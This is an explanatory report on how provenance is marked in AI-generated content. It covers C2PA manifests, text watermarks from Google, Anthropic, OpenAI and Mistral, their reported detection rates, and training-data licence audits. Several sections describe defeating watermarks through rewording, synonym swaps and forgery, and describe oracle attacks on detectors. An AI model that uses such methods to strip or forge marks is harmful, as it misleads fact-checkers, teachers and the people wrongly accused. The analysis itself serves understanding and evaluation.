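Young and colleagues reserve the term "high-confidence" for cases in which a checker can verify claims about a file's origin and edits with certainty under defined conditions. They accept either a C2PA manifest that is still attached and passes its checks or, if the manifest is missing, a valid copy that the checker recovers through the watermark. Both routes depend on a signer who works in a secure environment.

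The second route would also help with the conflict that Nemecek and colleagues found. If an AI company's watermark led to the manifest the company issued when it made the picture, a checker could show that manifest next to the newer one, and the reader would see the missing step.

A watermark that leads to no manifest fits neither route to a high-confidence result. This affects current public checkers, which may return a result based on SynthID alone when someone uploads a screenshot. Microsoft's team wants public tools to show only high-confidence results, or at least to separate the weaker ones clearly. Both routes end in a C2PA manifest, which suits Microsoft as a founder of C2PA, but the weaknesses of watermarks without manifests still justify ranking them lower.

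The team also wants companies to take precautions, such as using several watermarks or unique keys, before they open a detector to the public. If an attacker learns to defeat one mark, another may still work. The results in *Made to Measure* support using several marks for ordinary robustness, but that is a different test from resisting an attacker who has access to the detector.

Some content can't have the full combination, because there is still no reliable watermark for pure black-and-white pictures and C2PA's specification doesn't yet cover every new type of media. For higher-risk abuse, Young and colleagues suggest that companies consider adding fingerprints and checking the three signals in sequence.

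They would keep the weaker signals available to forensic investigators. Under that rule, Snopes could still have found the SynthID mark in the McConnell picture, but an ordinary user who checked a screenshot might have seen no result, or a result with a clear warning. Fewer people would act on false alarms, but more would have to wait for a fact-checker.

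## Text watermarks from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

When someone copies a chatbot's answer into an email, there is no file to hold a Content Credential and there are no pixels to alter, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now mark text this way, using methods developed from academic proposals from 2022 and 2023.

### How a secret key steers a word

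A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 400 tokens are roughly 300 English words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one at random. Suppose a chatbot is writing a caption for the flooded railway station and has reached "The platform was". The model might give "flooded" a probability of 50%, "closed" 30% and "underwater" 20%. Any of the three would make sense, so readers won't notice which one the software draws.

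A text watermark replaces the random draw a language model uses to choose each word with one that depends on a secret key. *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), from the French AI company Mistral, explains this with coin tosses. Someone who generates heads and tails from a secret number gets a sequence that looks random, but they can regenerate it later and check whether another sequence matches. A fair coin has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching a given run of 12 tosses. A text detector makes the same comparison with words.

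In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published one of the first practical schemes. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then raises the probability of the green tokens. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. It would contain 130 or more by chance about once in 90,000 times. The scheme's weakness is that it changes what the model writes, because green tokens appear more often than they otherwise would.

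Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had proposed a way to avoid this in 2022. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the software picks the candidate with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that candidate. If r is 0.60 for "flooded", 0.75 for "closed" and 0.90 for "underwater", the results are 0.36, 0.38 and 0.59, so the caption gets "underwater". Over many keys, the software picks each word exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. The detector looks for words whose r is unusually close to 1. But the same key and context always produce the same word, so a user who repeats a prompt may get the same answer every time.

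### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024 and released its code. The software draws several candidates using the model's probabilities, and the same word can come up more than once. The candidates then play a knockout tournament. For each round, the key and the four preceding tokens give every word a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins each match, and a random toss settles ties. With two rounds and four candidates, the caption might have these scores:

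| Word | Model's probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flooded | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| closed | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| underwater | 20% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the software draws "flooded", "closed", "underwater" and "flooded" again. In the first match, "flooded" beats "closed". In the second, "underwater" ties with the other "flooded" and wins the random tiebreak. In the final, "underwater" beats "flooded", so the chatbot writes "underwater", which scored 1 in both rounds. Google's published version uses 30 rounds. Running them all directly would take more than a billion candidates, so the software calculates the tournament's effect on the probabilities instead.

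The detector recalculates the scores of the words in a text and averages them. The average for unmarked text is about 0.5, because its writer did not use the key. How far marked text rises above that depends on how much choice the model had. Take a single round with two candidates. If both are the same word, the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of them scores 1 three quarters of the time. The expected score is therefore

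1/2 + d/4

where d is the chance that the two candidates differ. For the caption, d is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62, and the expected score is 0.655. If the model were 99% sure of one word, d would be about 0.02 and the expected score 0.505, which is almost no trace.

A weak watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. If every word were as open as the one in the caption, and the operator accepted false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts, a detector for this one-round watermark would find about 44% of marked texts at 50 tokens, 79% at 100 and 98% at 200. In real texts, the context forces some words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Computer code and arithmetic also offer few free choices.

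The tournament doesn't change each word's overall odds, because two different candidates are equally likely to have the higher score when averaged over all keys. According to *Watermarking* (2026), Google tested the effect on quality on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings.

Editing damages the watermark disproportionately because each token's scores depend on that token and the four before it, so one replacement can spoil five sets of scores. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only 59% of positions keep all five tokens intact (0.9⁵). At 25%, the share falls to 24%.

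### Where each company applies its mark

The three companies differ in where they mark text and whom they allow to check it.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key | textGrain |
| Where it applies | Gemini | Supported Claude models, worldwide | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere |
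| Who may use the detector | Testers whom Google admits | Approved organisations and selected business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

The code Google released lets any developer watermark a model's text with their own key and detect that watermark. It can't be used to detect Google's own watermark, because Google keeps its key secret. In May 2025 Google announced a website that checks text, images, audio and video for its watermarks. The company gave a first group of testers access and opened a waiting list for journalists and researchers.

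Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August 2026, after signing the EU's code of practice on marking AI output. It chose to mark text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the mark by region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models, some of them released long before the announcement. Text from six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how predictable the output is. The mark also appears in text from Claude models on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

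In August Anthropic said it would soon offer a detector, and by early December it was in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some companies that must check their own Claude output. Neither of Anthropic's explanations includes a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Google's published results are only a rough guide to Claude, because the rates depend on how much freedom a model has in choosing its words.

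OpenAI had earlier held back a text watermark, but it announced one, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU were to get the mark over the following weeks. API customers, who build OpenAI's models into their own products, can turn it on in any country, but it is off by default. OpenAI decides case by case who may use the detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark and does not identify the user.

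These choices limit what anyone can learn from a negative result. A teacher in Canada who gets one from OpenAI's detector learns very little, because ChatGPT does not mark text there by default. A school would need three separate approvals to check an essay for all three companies' watermarks, because each detector recognises only its owner's key. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported on 2 December that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

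### What a match can show

A watermark match shows that a model probably chose many of the words, but it doesn't establish who the author is. If a journalist writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the facts and the argument are hers, but Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark. If she writes in English and asks Claude only to correct the punctuation, Claude copies nearly all her words and makes too few choices of its own for a detector to find a watermark.

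Anthropic concludes that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. In an interview for a Chinese science newspaper (樊晓丽, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*), Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, said his method has the same limit. It measures how words relate to a key, not which ideas in the text matter. Li also said it can't estimate how much of a document came from AI.

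None of the three watermarks identifies the chatbot's user. This protects people who have good reason to hide their use of AI, but it also means a newspaper cannot use a match to trace whoever sent it a fabricated statement.

### textGrain and its budget for randomness

Li wrote the report with OpenAI staff and was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania when OpenAI published it. He explains textGrain with a sentence about the weather, in which the model gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% chance each. With half of the possible keys, "warm" has a 70% chance, and with the other half it has a 30% chance. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance. A detector with the right key checks how often the text contains the words that the key made more likely.

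The method is named for how OpenAI controls the strength of this push. Entropy measures the randomness left in a choice. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example uses up 0.12 bits. Under a scheme like Aaronson's, the key determines the word and uses up the whole bit. A stronger push makes the mark easier to find, but it also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Earlier schemes had strength settings too, but Li says it was hard to tell how much randomness a given setting removed. With textGrain, the developer sets a limit on that loss directly.

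The budget needs adjusting for each language. Li says settings tuned on English can't simply be carried over to Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and in how predictable their words are. The same caution applies to the EU's 24 official languages, so a rate measured on English passages may not hold for Finnish or Hungarian.

### What OpenAI's detection rates mean in practice

OpenAI set its detector to flag about 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. At that setting, Rijo reports, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did "substantially" worse on mathematics passages, as expected from the tournament example for text with few free choices.

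Czech technology journalist Dolejš (2026) reports in *OpenAI zavede vodoznaky pro AI text, neprůstřelné však zdaleka nejsou* that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, the detector found the watermark in about 92% of passages before any changes, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words and 17% after they replaced 25%. He remarks that anyone who can use "Find and Replace" in Word could remove the watermark.

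Suppose an editor receives 1,000 texts of 400 tokens each, and 300 of them carry OpenAI's watermark. These rates would give the following results.

| | Marked texts found (of 300) | Marked texts missed | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged (of 700) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewording | 276 | 24 | 7 | 98% |
| 10% of words replaced | 198 | 102 | 7 | 97% |
| 25% of words replaced | 51 | 249 | 7 | 88% |

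Rewording makes the detector miss far more texts, but most of its flags are still correct. After heavy rewording, the detector leaves 942 texts unflagged. OpenAI's models wrote 249 of these, so an editor who treated them all as human writing would misjudge about a quarter of them.

The result also depends on how common marked texts are. If only 10 of the 1,000 carried the mark, a detector with a 1% error rate would find 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so more than half of the people flagged would be innocent. A university that screened every student's essay could easily be in this position. It could ask the detector's operator for a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more marked essays.

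Li thinks textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy a chatbot's answer and pass it on unchanged. He recommends treating a match as a reason for a person to look more closely and never as a verdict.

### Tests by outsiders

Research on forged text watermarks dates to at least 2024, when Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich attacked schemes similar to Kirchenbauer's. They reported that for less than $50 an attacker could learn enough from a model's answers to forge or remove its watermark, with an average success rate above 80%. A forged watermark could make an honest writer look like a cheat, or make a threat appear to come from a company's model. OpenAI's figures for length and rewording do not measure how well textGrain resists forgery. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a May study for the European Commission,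 reviews the available methods at a high level.

Later tests of SynthID-Text focus on removing the watermark, and their results vary widely. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the most effective rewording removed the mark in 14% of attempts, while replacing words with synonyms succeeded in 3% to 11%. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examines whether a court could rely on the marks. Its detector found SynthID's mark in only 20% of marked texts (59) before paraphrasing, and 58 of those lost it afterward. The detector also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. The same paper cites another test, in which detection fell to about 50% after a strong paraphrase and 23% after translation.

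The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. A detector that finds few watermarks in unedited text has little margin, so a light paraphrase can push the remaining ones below the threshold. The forensic study also tested Kirchenbauer's scheme and another academic one, and found their watermarks in only 30% and 17% of marked texts before any paraphrase. Poor results from all three methods, including SynthID, suggest that the texts or settings were hard for any watermark. SynthID's detector can return "uncertain" instead of a verdict, and it did so for the 80% of marked texts in which it did not find the watermark.

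Detection also depends on how much of the text is rewritten. In OpenAI's own test, detection fell by almost 50 percentage points when the share of replaced words rose from 10% to 25%, so two studies with modestly different paraphrases can reach opposite conclusions about the same watermark. For an editor, the most cautious reading is that SynthID's mark often survives light changes, but nobody should count on it after a thorough rewrite.

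If SynthID's detector performed on the editor's 1,000 texts as it did in the forensic study, it would find 60 of the 300 marked texts and wrongly flag about 38 of the other 700, so nearly four in ten of its flags would be mistakes. The study also reports that a standard typing-test sentence can exceed the detection threshold, and recommends against treating the mark as evidence of who wrote a text.

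Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, published *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026) before any of the EU deployments. He also suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of hiding special characters in their text, but Anthropic has since said that it adds none, and OpenAI says the same of textGrain. The companies largely agree with him about removal. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite erases its watermark, but says it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That reply works when a person has rewritten every sentence, but it is less convincing when another program does the rewriting, since a machine still wrote the text.

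### OpenAI's comparison with SynthID

OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", which included SynthID's text watermark. Rijo found no figures for the comparison in OpenAI's documents. The claim is hard to judge without them, because a developer can make almost any text watermark easier to detect by letting the key use up more of the model's randomness. A fair comparison has to let each watermark use up the same amount of randomness, and state the length of the texts and the false-positive rate.

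Outsiders can test the method to some extent, because OpenAI published a technical report with the announcement and plans to open-source the technology. In October, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) examined whether adding up a score for each word can still be the best way to detect textGrain, and *TextSeal2* (2026) proposed a rival watermark.

Mistral compared the competing methods directly. It generated 256-token texts with its own model, matched the methods on how similar they made a model's repeated answers, and allowed one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked texts, a tenth of the rate OpenAI allowed. It detected its own Keyrings watermark 91% to 95% of the time, more often than SynthID-Text, textGrain or TextSeal2. Keyrings also had the highest detection rate on two Qwen models, which Mistral did not make.

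Mistral sells AI models and wanted its own watermark to win, so its ranking deserves the same caution as OpenAI's. Mistral publishes the test conditions, so others can repeat the comparison. It also had a computer check the proofs of its mathematical guarantees, including the guarantee that each word keeps the model's original probability. Those proofs don't cover the detection rates, which come from experiments.

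Much of Mistral's design came from researchers outside the large companies. Keyrings picks words with the same mathematical method as Aaronson's 2022 proposal, and gives the software many keys to choose from so that repeated prompts don't produce identical answers. An optional feature that adds more variety comes from work by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev. Two of those three helped show in 2024 how cheaply an attacker could forge a text watermark.

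None of this tests the versions people use in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where the company controls the settings, the key and the detector. Li defends restricting access to the detector as a guard against oracle attacks, in which someone with unlimited access could keep rewording a text until the mark disappeared. That risk justifies limiting the number of checks, but a contracted auditor could still measure the error rates, as with SynthID's image detector.

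*Watermarking* proposes an audit for the EU's marking rules. The auditor would limit how often a detector may wrongly attribute a text to a company and, separately, how often it may wrongly clear one. The auditor would then calibrate the detector on texts of known origin, including texts edited in the ways the company says its mark can survive. OpenAI's approved researchers could start by testing the passages behind the company's own figures, then repeat the tests in the EU's other languages.

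## Tools that record where training data came from

A text watermark detector can point to the company whose model wrote a passage, but not to the writers whose work the model learned from. The photographer who suspects that an image generator trained on her flood pictures has the same problem. Only the developer's data records could settle the question, and these are often missing. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists the data behind music models in a table of 105 entries, 43 of which are described only by a code meaning undisclosed, in-house or web-collected.

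### What a dataset record should hold

A full record for the flood pictures would have five parts:

- The source, meaning the website a crawler copied them from and the date.
- The licence, meaning the terms on which the owner lets others use them.
- The creator, here the photographer.
- Consent, meaning whether she agreed to AI training, and whether anyone recognisable in the pictures did.
- The processing steps, such as resizing, filtering, adding captions and merging with other data.

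Consent needs its own entry because a photographer may have allowed people to republish a picture years before anyone trained an image generator.

Books3 is an example of how these details get lost. It held 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset circulated under the MIT licence, which programmers use to give away code, although the books' owners had given no permission. In 2020 the volunteer research group EleutherAI merged Books3 with 21 other sources into a collection called The Pile. The group's paper on The Pile named Bibliotik, but a paper isn't distributed with the data. Developers then trained models on the books, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA, and released those models under their own terms, which did not mention Bibliotik.

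In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright owners, forced the withdrawal of Books3, but this could not remove the books from models already trained on them. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, a US federal court held that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, in a settlement approved in July 2026. The source of the books therefore mattered more than their licence, and a record with a correct licence field but no source field would have left out the piracy that led to the settlement.

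Merging datasets also brings together licences that conflict. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which compares the meanings of sentences, is part of 1,656 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. It is labelled Apache-2.0, a permissive licence, but the label doesn't show the licences of its training data. Its makers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no licence and three have "share-alike" terms, which require anyone who adapts the work to pass on the same conditions.

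To measure how common such losses are, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing both, and then to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Share-alike terms reached the application in only 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%), compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. The permissive figure somewhat overstates how carefully developers preserve licences, because a programmer who puts an MIT licence on everything out of habit counts as having preserved one.

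These numbers measure lost information, not how often anyone broke the law. Share-alike terms bind a model's developer only if the model counts as an adaptation of its data, which remains disputed. The fair-use ruling also suggests that some developers may need no licence. The study could trace only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data.

### The licence audit of 2023

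The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers centred at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to manually repair records of where training data came from. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a language model learns to follow instructions.

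For each dataset, an annotator gathered the licences shown on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their code and data. The annotator then looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data itself, rather than to the accompanying code. When a dataset had several licences, the team recorded the strictest conditions.

| Site | Datasets with no licence shown | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
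|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The audit cut the share with no licence to 31%. The last column combines datasets that a site labelled wrongly with datasets whose restrictions it left out. A wrong label is more dangerous than a missing one, and the detailed counts separate the two. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The annotators agreed on 176 of these, found no licence for 164, and found that the makers had restricted the other 122 to non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

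Some of the results depend on legal judgements. The team treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms made up 12.3% of all the licences it recorded, and lawyers dispute whether they bind someone who downloads a dataset that another person generated. The two studies also disagree about datasets with no licence. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat them as commercially usable, because their makers imposed no conditions. Jewitt and colleagues start from the default rule of copyright, under which a work with no licence comes with no permission to use it. The first reading lets a developer use 570 more of the audited datasets than the second.

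The Initiative also published a tool that filters the datasets by licence and writes a "Data Provenance Card", a structured file listing the sources, licences, creators and languages of the datasets a developer selects. When two collections are merged, their cards can be joined, which preserves the kind of details that were lost when Books3 was merged. The card still depends on what dataset makers report about their own licences. An auditor who trusted the MIT label on Books3 would have approved its licence and could have found the problem only from the source entry.

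### How websites closed to AI crawlers

Most training text comes from the web, where page owners rarely attach a licence. The usual signal of what a website permits is robots.txt, a file listing the crawlers that may not visit some or all of its pages. It dates from the 1990s and cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

The Initiative's study *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined how these signals had changed on websites in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large text collections that developers use for training. The researchers took the 2,000 largest websites in each collection, about 3,950 after removing duplicates, and a random 10,000 that appear in all three. They used monthly copies from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

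Each site counts in proportion to its tokens, so a newspaper with a vast archive counts for more than a personal blog. Sites that completely barred at least one AI crawler held about 1% of the tokens in the three collections in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites alone it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service were stricter still, restricting crawling or AI use for 45% of C4.

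These results count sites that barred at least one AI crawler, and few sites barred them all. Among C4's largest sites, those barring OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, against 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Meta's low figure probably reflects site owners' unfamiliarity with its crawler rather than a preference for it, because they have to name every crawler they want to keep out and many know only the famous ones. Some also get the names wrong, and 4.5% of the websites barred crawlers that Anthropic doesn't recognise as its own but allowed its real one, ClaudeBot.

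The trend continued after 2024, though later counts aren't comparable with earlier ones because they treat all websites alike. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the top million websites completely blocked OpenAI's crawler in August and September 2025, compared with 4.0% for Google's ordinary search crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of 3,369 reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of 710 misinformation sites. A developer who obeys robots.txt therefore now collects from a worse selection of news, though nobody has shown that this makes models less accurate.

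A site that now blocks crawlers can still be in the training data. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so a newspaper in it that blocked every crawler in 2024 remains in every copy. A dataset record therefore needs the crawl date and the site's rules on that day. Even this information doesn't establish consent, and Longpre and colleagues do not treat the absence of a restriction as permission.

### The Initiative since 2024

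The group next widened its licence audit to 3,916 datasets of text, speech and video. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, compared each dataset's licence with the terms of its sources. Only about a quarter to a third of the datasets had non-commercial licences, but measured by quantity, 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video came at least partly from sources with non-commercial restrictions. These restrictions usually came from OpenAI's terms for text and from the rules of websites such as YouTube for speech and video. The text figure depends heavily on the same disputed reading of OpenAI's terms.

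Its latest large study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), analysed 2.2 billion model downloads from Hugging Face. The share of downloads going to models whose training data was disclosed and available fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, which supplied its internal download records, so this study was less independent of a large platform than the earlier audits.

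The Initiative's weakness is staffing. MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI* lists five of its six MIT people as past members, most of them former graduate students, and says volunteers from other institutions take part. Longpre and others still gave the Initiative as an affiliation in December 2025. A licence audit goes out of date as soon as people upload new datasets, and volunteers who have graduated may struggle to keep tracing thousands of them by hand.

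### Standards written by companies

Companies that buy data have their own reasons for wanting records of its origin. IBM and 18 other companies wrote the Data Provenance Standards of the Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large businesses. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Alliance had in mind the case of Everalbum, a photo app. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete its facial-recognition algorithms, partly because it could not show where it had obtained valid consent from users.

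The standards cover eight areas, which Cisco engineer Lisa Bobbitt listed in a talk, *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*: source, lineage (what has happened to the data over time), legal rights, privacy, age, type, intended use and restrictions. Version 1.0.0 also covers the wording shown to people when a company asks for their personal data, according to the trade publication CMS Critic. As written, the standards are close to the five-part record for the flood pictures, with consent included.

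*Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes the best published test of the standards, which IBM ran itself. IBM asked its dataset developers and researchers to fill in the records for several kinds of data, and its ethics experts checked the answers. Some people struggled with the wording. IBM advised the Alliance to drop a question about whether data was anonymised, because answering it correctly requires knowledge of several legal definitions, and to ask instead which privacy tool the maker had used. IBM says the standards helped shorten its reviews of new data. This is weak evidence, because IBM gives no figure, changed other processes at the same time, and helped write the standards.

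In March 2025 the Alliance passed the work to OASIS, a non-profit standards body, with Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat as founding sponsors (OASIS, 2025). Employees of Cisco, IBM and Microsoft chair the committee. The committee published a draft dated 7 May 2026 and took public comments until 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

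Bobbitt put that draft to the committee's eight voting members in a public thread, *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026). C2PA's members, by contrast, need approval to disclose their discussions. The draft needed five votes and got six, three from Cisco, two from the data company Blue Street Data and one from IBM. Although the process was open, all the votes came from employees of three companies, and nobody on the list of voters spoke for authors or photographers. The design reflects their absence, since it serves the sellers and buyers of datasets rather than photographers.

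None of the eight areas includes a test of whether the entries are true. The issuer fills them in, and a buyer can check them only by doing the same research as the Initiative's annotators. Getting publishers to fill in the entries is also a problem. OASIS says that Hugging Face has built the Alliance's framework into its model cards, the description pages for models, but few publishers use even the existing field for training datasets. The German standards body DIN lists a separate international standard on data provenance, ISO/IEC 5181, as having reached its final draft in July 2026.

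Croissant has spread further because it saves developers work. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for benchmarks of AI hardware, released the format in March 2024. A Croissant file describes a dataset's files and columns in a standard way, so that a training program can load the data without custom code. It also has fields for the creator and the licence, and can include a hash of each data file, which developers can use to check that they downloaded the file described. Hugging Face and the data-science site Kaggle generate Croissant files automatically. But Hugging Face copies the licence from what the uploader entered, so the Croissant file repeats any mistake the uploader made.

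Early versions of the C2PA specification had a "training and data mining" assertion that let a photographer state inside the signed manifest that nobody may train AI on her picture. Version 2.0 dropped it. Rosenthol, of Adobe, explained in March 2024 that the assertion had moved, technically unchanged, to a group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership. Le Meur (2024), who works on a rival way of stating such preferences, noted that another Adobe employee led this group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, and that its specification is not a C2PA product.

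Two years later, some people still thought C2PA had a standard opt-out statement. After an EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM assertions" (TDM stands for text and data mining), C2PA (2026) clarified in January that it has no standard TDM assertion and considers the matter outside its scope, though others may build extensions. C2PA's steering committee includes several companies that train AI models, which benefit from the lack of an opt-out in the core specification. That alone doesn't show a motive, since version 2.0 also removed people's identities. The missing opt-out has little practical effect as long as social networks strip the manifest, because they would strip the opt-out with it.

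### Opt-outs and licences for rights holders

Artists and musicians have tried to build what these standards leave out. In 2022 Spawning, a start-up whose founders include the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, opened a search site called Have I Been Trained? It let artists look for their pictures in LAION-5B, the list of several billion image links used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and add them to a do-not-train registry. Stability AI, which made Stable Diffusion, agreed to leave registered works out of a later version. The registry works mainly with web addresses, so it doesn't catch copies of a picture reposted elsewhere.

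In May 2024, OpenAI announced a more ambitious tool, Media Manager, which was to let creators identify their works and choose whether OpenAI could train on them. The company aimed to have it ready by 2025 but missed that date. TechCrunch reported in January 2025 that people who had worked at the company did not remember the tool as a priority. Creators could still use a form to ask OpenAI to exclude individual images, or block its crawler. Because only OpenAI can search its own training data, Media Manager would have been able to find copies that Spawning could not, but creators would have had to trust OpenAI with both the search and the result.

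Fairly Trained is a non-profit that certifies models trained only on data that the developer licensed, owns, or took from the public domain. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, founded it in January 2024. Developers apply by describing their data and how they checked the rights to it, and Fairly Trained reviews what they submit. The certificate is useful to buyers who want a model without legal risk, but it doesn't help artists whose work is in an uncertified model, since the developers most likely to have used that work have no reason to apply.

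Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets websites set a price for the use of their pages. A group of publishers and websites, including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, launched it in September 2025. A line in the robots.txt file points to a machine-readable licence with terms such as a fee for each visit or for each answer that uses the page. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in 2025 for a simpler signal. Its drafts let a site state which uses it accepts, such as search but not AI training, without naming any crawler, so site owners would not have to keep up with crawler names. Longpre and colleagues had recommended this in *Consent in Crisis*. The working group's charter excludes enforcement.

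| Tool | What outsiders can check | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning's registry | Whether a work is on the list | Whether the developer removed it before training |
| Fairly Trained | Whether a model has a certificate | Whether the developer described all its data |
| RSL | Whether a crawler paid or accepted the terms, if the site can block it | What the developer does with the page afterwards |
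| IETF preferences | What the site asked for | Whether the developer complied |

Blocking crawlers is the only part of this that a website controls, and it can fail. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a network company that sells tools for blocking crawlers, reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers from changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared one (*terms.txt*, 2026). Perplexity disputed the report. A site owner relying only on robots.txt would have had no way of noticing such crawling. *terms.txt* describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people are trying to use as a licensing system.

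The EU's AI Act gives the signals some force by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs that software can read. On 2 June 2026, the Commission's AI Office held a workshop on which formats should count. CEPIC (2026), which represents picture agencies, urged it to recognise the metadata that news photographers already write into their files. This would suit agencies, whose pictures often have this metadata, but it would not protect copies that have lost it. Whether Spawning's list, RSL or the IETF's vocabulary matters in Europe may depend more on which formats the Office recognises than on which works best.

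### Tracing an answer back to its training text

Someone who doesn't want to rely on the developer's account of the training data could try to trace a model's output back to it. OLMoTrace, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in April 2025, does this for Ai2's own OLMo language models. A user selects an answer, and the tool finds passages in it that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It searches several trillion tokens in seconds.

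A match shows that the text was in the training data, which is usually what an author wants to know. It doesn't show that the matched document caused the answer, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of others, and the tool misses ideas the model has reworded. The method also needs the complete training data, which Ai2 publishes but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't. The fall in downloads of models with available data suggests that the method applies to a shrinking share of the models people use.

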